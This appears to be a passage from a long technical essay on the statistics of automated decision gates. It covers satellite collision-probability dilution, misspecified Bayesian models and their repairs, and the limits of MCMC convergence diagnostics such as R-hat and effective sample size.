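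Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, concedes that some of the false statements are trivial, but he worries that analysts use a posterior to answer any question they like without knowing which answers to distrust. In his example, which is unrelated to satellites, an analyst has ten measurements from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wants to know the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, which is 10. Martin simulated 1,000 such data sets and used a prior designed for estimating this ratio. The posterior usually gave a probability close to 1 to the false statement that the ratio was at most 9.

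Balch and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a method should give a false statement 99% belief at most 1% of the time, and likewise for every other level. Ordinary probabilities can't meet this standard for every possible statement, but confidence regions can. A 99% region contains the true value in 99% of repetitions, and the method gives a statement 99% belief only if it is true for every value in the region.

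### Two more cautious rules and their cost

A collision gate can meet this standard by using the regions directly. The operator draws a region around each object's estimated position and plans a manoeuvre if the two regions come close enough for a collision. Balch and colleagues calculate that if the regions extend four standard deviations, the chance of missing a real collision is at most 0.227%, however poor the tracking, provided the stated errors are right.

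Another rule comes from the engineer Salvatore Alfano. When the error is large enough to dilute the collision probability, the operator reduces the assumed error until the probability peaks, then compares that maximum with the usual threshold. In one real encounter that Hejduk and colleagues describe, this raised the probability from about 7 in 10 million to 4.6 in 10,000.

Hejduk and colleagues tested both rules on about 11,000 close passes of twelve NASA spacecraft in 2017 and 2018. The table shows how many passes would have required action under each rule, counting only those in which the error was large enough to cause dilution.

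| Days before closest approach | Usual rule | Maximum probability | Ellipse overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 | 59 | 111 | 378 |

Two days ahead, when operators typically have to commit, the maximum-probability rule doubles the number of manoeuvres in this group. The overlap rule with a 95% region multiplies it by 7.6, and using a 90% or 99% region instead made little difference. The increase across all encounters is smaller (about 1.6-fold for the maximum-probability rule) because most encounters that already call for action have good enough tracking.

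The maximum-probability rule still misses most direct hits when tracking is poor. If the tracking error is the same in both directions, the maximum probability depends only on the estimated gap and the objects' combined radius, and it exceeds 1 in 10,000 when the gap is less than about 61 times that radius. When the tracking error is 100 times the combined radius, most direct hits have an estimated gap larger than this, so the rule would flag about 17% of them, compared with none under the usual rule.

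### Why NASA presumes a miss

Hejduk and colleagues, who work on NASA's collision warnings, agree that a low probability from poor data is not evidence of safety. They classify such an encounter as "no conclusion" and recommend staying on course anyway. They think an operator needs positive evidence to justify a manoeuvre, because thrusters can stick, other parts can fail, and the satellite may stop collecting scientific data until it returns to its normal orbit.

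Hejduk and colleagues also argue that operators already live with far greater risks. About 500,000 pieces of debris of at least one centimetre orbit the Earth, and almost any of them could disable a spacecraft. The catalogue operators used contained only about 22,000 objects, so they could do nothing about the other 95%. Hejduk and colleagues expected a new US Air Force radar, the Space Fence, to make the catalogue three to ten times as large, mostly by adding objects that only one sensor would track. They say it would be odd if operators suddenly had to dodge objects that had been there all along and whose positions were poorly known.

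The argument from untracked debris is weaker than it looks. Untracked objects pose about the same risk whether or not the satellite dodges a tracked one, and being unable to prevent most collisions is no reason to allow a preventable one. But the comparison is valid when tracking is extremely poor, because a manoeuvre then does hardly more good than a move in a random direction, and it uses fuel.

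The choice of default matters most when operators don't trust the numbers. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, note that solar activity or bad tracking can introduce errors that the stated uncertainty doesn't include. If the default were to presume a collision, the operator would have to move the satellite without reliable data for choosing a manoeuvre that would reduce the risk. They also warn that adding caution at every step makes it impossible to know how cautious the final decision is.

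Their paper says that, as of 2024, NASA presumes a miss unless it has good evidence of a potential collision, which it defines as a computed probability above 1 in 10,000. Hejduk and Snow report that the European Union's tracking partnership, EUSST, and the French and Japanese space agencies also compare the collision probability with a threshold, with only minor variations. Operators try to decide as late as they safely can because better tracking often resolves the question.

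### Testing whether the objects will collide

Carpenter and colleagues start from the opposite hypothesis, that the gap is small enough for a collision. They calculate a p-value, the probability that tracking errors would produce an estimate at least as far from a collision as the one observed if the hypothesis were true. If the p-value is below a chosen level, the operator rejects the hypothesis and stays on course.

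For small objects, the p-value is approximately e^(−D²/2S²), the second factor in the collision probability. The test drops the first factor, which is the one that causes dilution. A p-value threshold of 1% therefore misses about 1% of direct hits at any level of tracking error, as long as the stated errors are right. Early in a forecast, p-values of 10% to 50% are common. They mean that the data can't yet rule out a collision, not that the chance of one is that high.

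To compare the two methods, Carpenter and colleagues took 19,317 real encounters and made an artificial collision and an artificial miss from each. They made the collision by moving one object onto the other, and the miss by moving the recorded position part of the way towards a collision but keeping it outside the combined radius. They then added simulated tracking errors based on the real ones. Both methods separated collisions from misses well when the misses were far from the collisions, but when they were closer, using the p-value detected more collisions for any given rate of false alarms.

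Carpenter and colleagues call the comparison synthetic and caution that it may not carry over to real operations. One reason is that half of the cases were collisions, and the hardest misses were close to them. In orbit, misses are spread over the whole area that operators screen, and Carpenter and colleagues put the chance of a collision, before any tracking data, at about 1 in a million. A precise estimate near zero is then much stronger evidence of a collision than a vague estimate with the same p-value, because few misses would produce it. The factor that the test drops accounts for this difference.

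Suppose true gaps are spread evenly over the plane, and operators manoeuvre whenever the p-value is above 10%. If the tracking error is 10 times the combined radius, they make about 500 manoeuvres for each direct hit they avoid. If it is 100 times the radius, they make about 50,000. The usual collision probability threshold of 1 in 10,000 implies that a collision is 9,999 times as bad as an unnecessary manoeuvre. By that standard, the p-value rule is worthwhile at the smaller tracking error but not at the larger one.

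NASA's experience is similar. In preliminary results from Morris and colleagues, a p-value threshold of 1 in 10,000 led to about eight times as many manoeuvres as the current rule. They think even a 1% threshold would burden many operators too much, but that a threshold of 10% or higher could still match or beat the current rule's average detection rate. Carpenter and colleagues also expect more false alarms and call for a test on a very large set of past encounters before anyone adopts the method.

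### Do confidence distributions escape the problem?

*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) proposes using a confidence distribution to keep a full distribution over the gap while avoiding dilution. It looks like a posterior, but its error rates are guaranteed to be correct because it is built so that, over repeated data, the confidence it gives to gaps no larger than the true one is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

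In a simulation, two objects barely collided, with a true gap of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2. As the tracking error grew, the Bayesian probability of a miss rose and exceeded 95% more often. The confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in a miss only 5% of the time. In one example, with an estimated gap of 5 and an error of 2.5, the confidence distribution gave 22% confidence in a collision, while the flat-prior posterior gave a probability of just under 5%.

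Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, replied that this guarantee covers only one-sided statements, such as "the gap is less than 2". In their counterexample, the true gap is 2, but the confidence distribution tends to give high confidence to the false statement that the gap is at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. They grant that satellite operators care only about one-sided statements. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution*, argue that the guarantee is therefore enough, because a method needs protection only for the statement that matters. They add that a confidence distribution can put positive confidence on a gap of exactly zero, which violates the theorem's assumption of a finite peak.

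For a collision gate, then, Cunen and colleagues make the stronger case. But the confidence they assign to a collision works as a p-value, so it leads to the same extra manoeuvres, and it isn't a probability that an operator can weigh against costs. Lee and Lee illustrate this with an estimated gap of 1, a combined radius of 2 and an error of 100. The confidence in a collision is 100% to three decimal places, although an error that large makes a collision hard to distinguish from a gap of 50, and the flat-prior probability is 0.02%. Lee and Lee regard the 100% figure as a useful warning, but an operator who mistook it for the probability of a collision would move the satellite on almost no evidence.

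### A better prior, or a different threshold?

Bayesians can reply that the flat prior and careless thresholds are at fault, and that a realistic prior and explicit losses would fix both. Martin partly agrees. He writes that false confidence is no longer a concern if a genuine prior is available, because the method's errors average out over the cases the prior describes, although this is only as meaningful as the prior itself.

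A realistic prior is hard to find. Carpenter and colleagues first limited the flat prior to the area that operators screen for close passes. This usually made little difference, because by decision time the tracking error is much smaller than that area. They then estimated a prior from past encounters, which gave a distribution of gaps with a mean of 5.3 kilometres and a sharp peak at zero. For objects with a combined radius of 10 metres, that prior implies a 3.6% chance of a collision before any tracking, or one in every 28 encounters. This is far too high, since satellites in low orbit have dozens of close passes a day and Carpenter and colleagues count only one accidental collision, in 2009, that an operator's decision could have prevented. They suspect that numerical problems in the fit caused the error.

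Morris and colleagues tried the same method on records from the Hubble Space Telescope. The fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their own work and didn't publish the result. They also point out that most records come from encounters in which the objects passed far apart, so the shape of the prior near zero distance, where collisions happen, depends on the curve the analyst chooses. A clean safety record poses the same problem for estimating very low failure rates.

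But the flat prior may not be far wrong. Nobody steers debris, so it should be about equally likely to be anywhere within a few hundred metres. For two satellites, Morris and colleagues compared the combined collision probabilities over several years with the figure from a standard model of debris traffic. The combined probabilities closely matched the model's figure for NOAA 20 and were much higher than it for ICESat-2. Two satellites are a small sample, and the traffic model may be wrong, but neither comparison suggests that the computed probabilities are too low overall.

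If so, the main choice is where to set the threshold. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 would raise the share of direct hits that the gate flags from zero to 80% when the tracking error is 100 times the combined radius, but would also require many more manoeuvres. Balch and colleagues object that no single threshold gives the same detection rate at every level of tracking error. But an operator who wants to minimise total losses should accept more misses when the tracking is poor, because the operator then benefits less from each manoeuvre.

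The harm from a collision is harder to estimate. Each collision scatters debris that endangers the other satellites in nearby orbits, so an operator who counts only its own spacecraft will set the threshold too high. Hejduk and Snow defend a threshold of 1 in 10,000 as an acceptable balance between risk and disruption, and Hejduk and colleagues describe such choices as more a matter of prudence than of analysis. Stating the harms being weighed would let others challenge that balance.

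## Likelihoods that do not contain the truth

The guarantees of the more cautious rules for collision warnings hold only if the stated tracking errors are right. A Bayesian gate needs a likelihood that describes how the data arose, and almost no likelihood does so exactly. A model may treat related observations as independent, underestimate how often extreme values occur, leave out a cause, or describe conditions that have since changed. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, considers a wrong likelihood more troublesome than a wrong prior. The prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, but more data generally don't correct a wrong likelihood.

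Even if every possibility in the model is false, the gate still receives a probability that looks like any other.

### Where the posterior settles

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much worse a distribution p predicts the data than the true distribution g does:

KL(g, p) = the average of ln[g(y) / p(y)] over data y drawn from g

The KL divergence between p and g is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihoods of separate observations, so the log odds between two candidate values gain one term per observation. After n observations, the log odds are roughly n times the difference between the candidates' KL divergences. Even a tiny difference eventually outweighs the prior, and the posterior concentrates on the candidate with the smallest divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*,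 credit this result to Berk (1966).

Suppose the restart script fails 2% of the time, but the company's model allows only for good scripts, which fail 1% of the time, and bad ones, which fail 4% of the time. The divergence from the true failure rate is 0.0039 for a good script and 0.0063 for a bad one. If the company starts with even odds and sees 100 failures in 5,000 restarts, the posterior odds are about 190,000 to 1 that the script is good. A gate that permits restarts with a risk below 1.5% would let this script run, and further restarts would make the company more certain that the script is good.

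Allowing every rate between 0 and 1 would fix this example. In more complicated models, the closest candidate can look reasonable and still be badly wrong about the quantity the gate uses. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, analyze fitting a normal distribution to data of some other shape. The closest normal distribution has the true mean and standard deviation, but all its other properties, including the probability of extreme values, follow from the assumed bell shape.

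A delivery drone might be allowed to land only if the chance of overshooting by more than four standard deviations is below 1 in 10,000. Under a normal model that chance is about 1 in 32,000, so the gate permits the landing. If the errors really follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal distribution but has fatter tails, the chance is about 1 in 560. Fifty test landings have only a 16% chance of including an error that large in either direction. A thousand would include three or four on average, while the normal model predicts 0.06. Anyone who compared those two figures would see the problem, but a gate that only computes the posterior doesn't compare them.

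Owhadi and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the normal model can understate the probability of an event six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of 14 million. They concede that a moderate amount of data would show that the true distribution in this case is not normal, but they worry about distributions that look normal in the middle and have fatter tails than the available data can reveal.

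### Why the width is wrong

By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior in a well-specified model with plenty of data is close to a normal distribution, and its width matches how much the estimate would vary from one data set to the next. A 95% posterior interval therefore contains the true value in about 95% of data sets.

Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for misspecified models. The posterior is still approximately normal and centred on a good estimate of the parameter value closest to the truth in KL divergence, but its width is no longer reliable. With one unknown parameter and n observations, the posterior variance is 1/(nV), where V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum. The actual variance of the estimate is J/(nV²), where J is the variance, across observations, of the slope of the log-likelihood at the closest value.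 In a well-specified model, J equals V and the two formulas agree. Statisticians call the second the sandwich variance because, with several unknowns, J sits between two copies of the inverse of V.

In one example, the model assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is 3, a 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean only 49% of the time. If the true value is 0.5, the interval is twice as wide as it needs to be. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) extends the theorem to many models that don't meet the usual smoothness conditions.

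Ignoring dependence between observations can easily make the width of the posterior wrong. Suppose a software company tests a new feature on 10,000 users, 50 at each of 200 client firms, and measures how much time each user saves. It will release the feature if the posterior probability that the feature saves time on average is above 95%. People at the same firm share equipment and habits, so their results have a correlation of 0.1, but the model treats all 10,000 results as independent.

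Let σ² be the variance of one user's result, m the number of users per firm and ρ the correlation. The total for a firm has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². The independent model includes only the first term, so the real variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9

The spread of the estimate is therefore √5.9, or about 2.4, times what the model assumes. The 10,000 users provide as much information about the average as about 1,700 independent ones.

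With a flat prior, the gate passes the feature when the estimate is more than 1.645 assumed standard errors above zero. If the feature has no effect and the users are independent, it passes 5% of the time. But 1.645 assumed standard errors are only 0.68 real ones, so the gate passes a feature with no effect about 25% of the time. A stricter threshold lowers this rate, but the rate becomes a larger multiple of what the model predicts.

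| Posterior probability required | False passes if users were independent | Actual false passes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 25% |
| 99% | 1% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 6% |

Testing at more firms doesn't change these rates, because the real and assumed errors shrink in proportion, but testing more users at each firm makes them worse. With 500 users per firm, a 95% gate passes a worthless feature 41% of the time. The company could avoid the problem by treating the 200 firm averages as its data, if it recorded which firm each user belonged to.

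### A posterior that misses the best model

Theorems showing that a posterior settles on the closest candidate usually require the prior to give some weight to that candidate's neighbourhood. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples that this condition is not enough when the model is wrong.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that using a likelihood that does not contain the truth can matter in ordinary regression. They simulated an outcome that depended on four of 50 explanatory variables. The candidates were linear models with standard priors that used the first *k* variables, for each *k* from 0 to 50. Every candidate assumed the same noise variance for every observation. However, a coin toss set every variable and the outcome to exactly zero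 in about half of the observations, and the rest had twice the average noise variance. One candidate with four variables still had the correct relationship and average noise variance.

Over 30 runs, the posterior favoured models with far too many variables instead of the best candidate, predicted badly and understated its own errors. *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (van Ommen, 2015) reports an average squared error about three times that of the best candidate over roughly the first 100 observations. Standard Bayesian inference eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 possible variables. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it might never recover with an unlimited number, though they didn't prove this. Standard Bayesian inference performed very well when the noise really was constant.

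The failure arises because Bayesian predictions average over many candidates, and the average can be closer to the truth in KL divergence than any single candidate. Here, the averaged prediction was very precise on the half of the data where everything was zero, which more than made up for its poor predictions on the other half. The posterior therefore scored very well on the average log probability it gave to each outcome, even though its estimates of the relationship were bad.

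In one run, the averaged prediction scored far better than the best single candidate after about 90 observations. If the model and prior had been right, the chance of such a large lead would have been below e⁻³⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. A prediction score that is too good can therefore be a sign that the model is wrong.

Grünwald and van Ommen describe their set-up as "evilly chosen", but the problem persisted, though it was smaller, when the easy points varied slightly. They also cite a study by de Heide that found the problem in temperature records from Seattle's airport and air-pollution data from London. A sensor that reads exactly zero whenever a machine is idle could produce similar data.

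### Certainty about equally wrong models

Some gates compare a few distinct explanations, such as that a component is healthy or that it is faulty. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied what happens when every explanation is wrong. In their simplest example, someone tosses a fair coin n times and compares two models, which give heads a 40% and a 60% chance. The models are equally wrong, so one might hope that each gets a posterior probability near 50%.

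If x of n tosses come up heads, the odds in favour of the 60% model are 1.5^(2x − n), because each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. The gap between the numbers of heads and tails typically grows to about √n, so the odds become enormous in one direction or the other, and chance determines which. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior probability lies between 1% and 99% in only 27% of data sets. After a million, it does so in 0.9%.

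The problem can persist for thousands of tosses even when one model is slightly better than the other. Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% model with one at 42%, which is closer to the truth, so its posterior probability must approach 1 as the tosses accumulate. After 1,000 tosses, 15% of data sets still gave the worse model a posterior probability above 99%. This happened in more than 1% of data sets at every size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. If the two models are wrong in the same direction, as with 40% and 42%, inference easily identifies the better one.

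Yang and Zhu investigated why Bayesian methods often give evolutionary trees a probability close to 100%, even when different analyses of the same species support conflicting trees. They simulated DNA sequences in which some sites evolved faster than others, then analysed them with a model that assumed equal rates. With 10,000 sites, the analysis gave the true tree a probability below 1% in 25% of data sets, and gave a wrong tree a probability above 99% in 17%. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich et al., 2020) documents similar overconfidence in well-known applications in economics and neuroscience.

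A defender of Bayesian inference could call this user error, since the analyst should have included the fair coin. Yang and Zhu acknowledge this position, but reply that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in any method, and that three decades of work on richer evolutionary models haven't removed the problem. The defence is right about the cause but offers limited help to the designers of a gate. They can add an intermediate state between healthy and faulty if they think of one, but the 99% figure doesn't indicate that one is missing.

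### How small can a harmful error be?

Owhadi and colleagues prove that a slightly wrong model can give a very wrong posterior, so operators cannot assume that a nearly correct model is safe to use. They measure the distance between two distributions by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For almost any model of a continuous quantity, and any distance, however small, changes to the model within that distance can push the posterior estimate to either end of the range that the original prior allowed, if the data are precise enough.

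In one illustration, the goal is to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation, 0.5. The model has a parameter θ, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Most of the distribution lies near 0 when θ is near 0, and near 1 when θ is near 1. By symmetry, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5.

We can now cut a very narrow notch around 0.5 in every distribution with θ below 0.999, leaving a billionth of the original density there. This hardly changes the probability of any event. But it makes 0.5 an almost impossible observation unless θ is at least 0.999, so the posterior estimate jumps to nearly 1. Cutting a similar notch in a different set of distributions could send the estimate to nearly 0 instead.

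The obvious objection is that this allows far too much. The notch has to sit exactly where the observation falls, so nobody could have put it there beforehand, and no plausible process would create it. The two models are close in total variation, but their likelihoods for the actual data differ by a factor of a billion, and Bayes' theorem uses those likelihoods.

Owhadi and colleagues reply that analyses of worst-case priors always choose the worst prior after seeing the data, as does conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), whose worst prior changes after a failure. Owhadi and colleagues then limit how much the likelihoods can vary. In their example, the analyst wants the probability that a value exceeds a safety limit and has fixed only the average that the prior predicts, so the prior probability can be at most 50%. If each candidate's probability for the whole data set must be within a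 factor of 2 of a reference value, the posterior probability can still reach 80%, and with a factor of 10 it can reach 99%.

The limit is less reassuring when it applies to each observation separately. If a candidate can be off by a factor of γ per observation, the highest possible posterior probability after n observations is

1 / (1 + γ^(−2n))

With an error of 1% per observation (γ = 1.01), this is 88% after 100 observations and over 99% after 250, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the errors in the likelihood.

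These are worst cases, in which every error pushes the same way and the prior has only one fixed feature. Owhadi and colleagues note that such bounds are not the only measure of robustness, and that Bayesian methods are robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with the restart script, which can only succeed or fail. These are good reasons not to expect an ordinary gate to behave like the notched model. But the theorems do show that a model's closeness to the truth in total variation doesn't guarantee that its posterior is close to the right one.

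### Weakening the likelihood

The best repair is usually a better model, such as one that gives each client firm its own average or allows for fatter tails. Jewson agrees that better models would fix many of these problems, but warns that flexible ones can be harder to interpret and slower to compute, and that even very complex ones can be wrong. The alternatives keep the model but change how the posterior is calculated from it. Jewson describes work on these alternatives as a new and fast-moving field, and the review doesn't name a best method.

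A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w, often called the learning rate:

p(θ | data, w) ∝ p(data | θ)^w × p(θ)

With w = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with w = 0 the data have no effect. With w = 0.5, each observation counts half as much. In the example with 200 firms, w = 1/5.9 gives the posterior the right width. An estimate that just reached 95% with w = 1 would now get 75%, and the gate would pass a worthless feature 5% of the time.

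Finding w is difficult when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. Grünwald and van Ommen use an algorithm called SafeBayes, which tries 25 values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, and scores how well a single candidate drawn at random from that posterior would predict the next observation. It keeps the value with the best average score. Because it scores single candidates instead of their average, a posterior can't improve its score by mixing bad models.

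SafeBayes performed far better than standard Bayesian inference in the regression with uneven noise, and only slightly worse when the model was correct. It needed about twice as many observations with uneven noise as with a correct model, which is reasonable because half of them carried little information. Choosing w to maximise the probability of the data, the usual Bayesian method, failed badly because that criterion rewards mixing.

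Learning is slower and takes more computation. With 10,000 observations, SafeBayes has to compute 250,000 posteriors. Grünwald and van Ommen assume independent observations, so their results don't show that SafeBayes would find the right w for the client firms.

A single w can't correct every estimate in a model. Suppose the software company gives half the users at each firm one version of the feature and half another. Correlation within firms now reduces the real variance of the difference to 0.9 times its value under the independent model, because whatever colleagues have in common cancels out. The value of w that corrects the overall average would make the interval for this difference about 2.6 times too wide, and the gate would block many real improvements.

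### Correcting the width directly

Sandwich corrections avoid this problem by adjusting each estimate separately. Jewson describes two versions. One changes the curvature of the log-likelihood, and the other replaces the log-likelihood with a formula based on its slope and the slope's estimated variance. With enough data, both give the posterior the sandwich variance for all the unknowns at once.

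To use a sandwich correction, the software company still has to specify which observations belong together. If it treated the 10,000 users as independent when estimating the variance of the slope, it would miss the correlation within firms again. Instead, it has to add up the slopes within each firm and estimate the variance from the 200 totals. With only ten firms, it would have only ten totals, and the correction could be far off.

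*Robust and Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins et al., 2020) describes a method that averages the posteriors from many data sets, each sampled with replacement from the original. This is particularly helpful when a gate compares distinct models. If a coin comes up heads 520 times in 1,000 tosses, the ordinary posterior favours a model with a 60% chance of heads over one with a 40% chance by about 11 million to 1. The bagged posterior gives the 60% model a probability of about 90%. With a fair coin, the ordinary posterior gives one of the two models a probability above 95% in 82% of data sets of this size, and the bagged posterior does so in about 10%.

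Bagging multiplies the computing time by the number of resampled data sets. It also makes the posterior wider than necessary, because it adds the ordinary posterior variance to the variation between data sets. If the model is correct, the two are equal and the intervals are about 40% too wide. If the company resamples whole firms, the intervals for the client firms are only 8% too wide, and a 95% gate passes a worthless feature about 4% of the time.

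Tempering, sandwich corrections and bagging do not change which candidate is closest to the truth. So with plenty of data, the drone's gate would still compute an overshoot probability of about 1 in 32,000 under any of them.

### Changing what the posterior learns

Generalised posteriors, also called Gibbs posteriors, replace the negative log-likelihood with another loss, so they can concentrate on a different parameter value from the standard posterior. Analysts often choose a loss that limits the influence of outliers. Under the logarithmic loss, a single outlier can move the estimate a long way, because the loss grows without bound as an observation becomes less probable under the model.

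A loss that discounts rare extreme readings can make the danger a gate is meant to prevent look smaller, because those readings may be the best evidence of it. A loss function also has no natural scale. Doubling it leaves the best estimate unchanged but, with plenty of data, halves the posterior variance, so someone has to calibrate the scale before the gate can use the resulting probabilities. If the loss doesn't come from a probability model, the gate has no posterior predictive probability of a future accident to compare with a threshold.

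A coarsened posterior, an idea Jewson attributes to Miller and Dunson, conditions on the model producing data close to the observed data instead of exactly the observed data. Small flaws in the model then matter less. In the brittleness example, the notch would be almost irrelevant if the neighbourhood that counts as close were wider than the notch. In practice, coarsening often amounts to a form of tempering.

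The analyst has to decide how much mismatch to tolerate, and that choice limits what the gate can learn. If the tolerance is one percentage point of total variation, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is practically indistinguishable from one of 1 in 200, however many restarts the company records. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the gate's decision would then depend on the prior.

If only part of a model is suspect, isolating that part may be better. Autenrieth, Karchev and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels*, do this for a type of exploding star that astronomers use to measure the expansion of the universe. New surveys will find huge numbers of candidates, most without a confirmed type, and astronomers have no reliable model for the other kinds of object among them. In a full Bayesian analysis, errors in modelling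 those other objects can distort both the classification and the measurement.

Autenrieth and colleagues take the probabilities of each object's type from a separate classifier and don't let the main analysis change them. They then repeatedly draw a type for every object, analyse only the objects labelled as the right kind of star, and average the posteriors. A gate could treat a log that mixes well-understood faults with unexplained sensor glitches the same way.

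This loses some precision, because the analysis no longer uses information from the objects it leaves out. The result also depends heavily on the classifier, whose probabilities have to be calibrated for the quantity the main analysis estimates. Autenrieth and colleagues show that good classification performance alone doesn't guarantee a reliable result.

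## What convergence diagnostics check, and why they miss omitted variables

Even when the likelihood is right, most gates can't compute the posterior exactly. They use software that approximates it and then runs automatic checks, called convergence diagnostics, on the approximation. These test whether the computation has found the posterior of the model it was given. They don't test whether the model itself is right, so a gate can pass every one of them and still give near certainty to a false statement.

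### How software samples a posterior

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the height of the posterior at any parameter value, up to an unknown constant. With one parameter, a computer can find the constant by adding up the heights on a fine grid. With 50 parameters and ten grid points for each, the grid would have 10⁵⁰ points.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this sum by wandering through the parameter values so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The Metropolis algorithm, an early version, repeats three steps:

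1. Propose a random move to a nearby value.
2. Divide the height of the posterior at the proposed value by its height at the current one. The unknown constant cancels.
3. Move if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, or else stay.

The resulting sequence is called a chain, and each value in it is called a draw. The gate estimates the probability that a treatment does harm as the share of draws in which its effect is harmful. Stan uses a faster version, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes long moves by simulating a ball rolling across a landscape whose valleys are the most probable values.

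The theory usually guarantees the right answer only as the number of draws grows without limit. With a finite number, the results can be almost arbitrarily bad (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019, *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*).

### What the standard checks measure

The most widely used diagnostic, R-hat, compares several chains that started in different places. Suppose there are several chains of N draws each. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and let B be N times the variance of the chains' averages. Then

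R-hat = √( [ (N − 1)W/N + B/N ] / W )

If the chains have explored the same distribution, their means are nearly equal and R-hat is close to 1. If four long chains each have a variance of 1, but two have means near 0 and two have means near 2, R-hat is about 1.53.

Software now usually cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, which exposes a chain that is still drifting. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives an example in which the cut raises R-hat from 1 to 1.56. Analysts used to accept values up to 1.1, but Vehtari and colleagues found that R-hat can dip below 1.1 well before the chains converge, and they recommend a limit of 1.01.

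The effective sample size allows for the fact that successive draws resemble each other. If ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart, then S draws are worth about

S / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours that fades geometrically, 4,000 draws are worth about 210. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least 400 effective draws from four chains. *Convergence fragility in probit Bayesian kernel machine regression* (2026), a simulation study of software for analysing mixtures of pollutants, uses 1.01 and 400 as its pass marks.

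Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also has its own diagnostic. The simulated ball should keep the same total energy, but the computer moves it in small steps, and steps too long for a sharply curved region produce large errors. The software records a divergent transition when the energy error exceeds a limit. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of these methods, explains that the locations of divergences often reveal the region the sampler can't explore.

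Repairing a likelihood can create such a region. For the software company that tests a feature at 200 client firms, a better model gives each firm its own average. At parameter values where the firms hardly differ, all 200 averages must lie close together, so the posterior narrows like the neck of a funnel. A sampler whose steps suit the wide part can miss the neck, which makes the firms look more different than they are. When each firm has few data, analysts can often remove the neck by rewriting the model in terms of each firm's standardised deviation from the overall average.

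### When the chains agree on the wrong answer

R-hat can only detect disagreement between chains. If all four chains in the example above had settled around 0, R-hat would be 1.00 even though the chains had missed half of the posterior. If a random starting point has an 80% chance of leading to the peak at 0, all four chains will end up there 41% of the time. More chains would make this less likely, but they wouldn't help if every plausible starting point led to the same peak.

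The traditional R-hat also misses some disagreements between chains because it compares only their averages. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains of 1,000 draws each, and repeated this 1,000 times. In one test, they gave one chain a third of the variance of the others, as if it had failed to explore the tails. In another, the chains sampled a distribution with infinite variance, and one chain was shifted by two units. The traditional R-hat stayed well below 1.1 every time.

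Their improved version detects both problems. It replaces each draw with its rank among all the draws, which limits the influence of extreme values, and converts the ranks to a bell-shaped scale. It then repeats the calculation with each draw's distance from the median, which reveals differences in spread, and reports the larger of the two results. Vehtari and colleagues say this version can also fail. Blassel (2026), in *Learning on-the-fly quasi-stationarity diagnostics from low-dimensional surrogates*, suggests that all such tests are better understood as diagnostics of nonconvergence, which can reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

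### Counting draws of a rare event

Chains that have converged can still be too short for a gate. If an event has probability p, the share of S independent draws in which it occurs has a relative standard error of

√( (1 − p) / (pS) )

Estimating a risk of 1 in 10,000 with a relative Monte Carlo standard error of 10% takes about a million effective draws. Four chains of 1,000 draws each, a common choice, have a 67% chance of containing no such event, even if every draw is independent.

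If an event occurs in one of 4,000 draws, its estimated risk is 2.5 in 10,000. A gate with a 1-in-10,000 threshold therefore permits an action only if the event occurs in none of the draws. It permits 45% of actions whose true risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the limit, and 14% of those whose true risk is 1 in 2,000. It also blocks 8% of actions whose true risk is only 1 in 50,000.

The standard diagnostics don't reveal this. Vehtari and colleagues propose a separate effective sample size for the tails, but it covers the 5% and 95% quantiles of the posterior, and 5% is 500 times the gate's threshold. They advise checking the specific quantity the decision depends on. If an event never occurs in the draws, its R-hat is zero divided by zero, which should alert an operator who looks.

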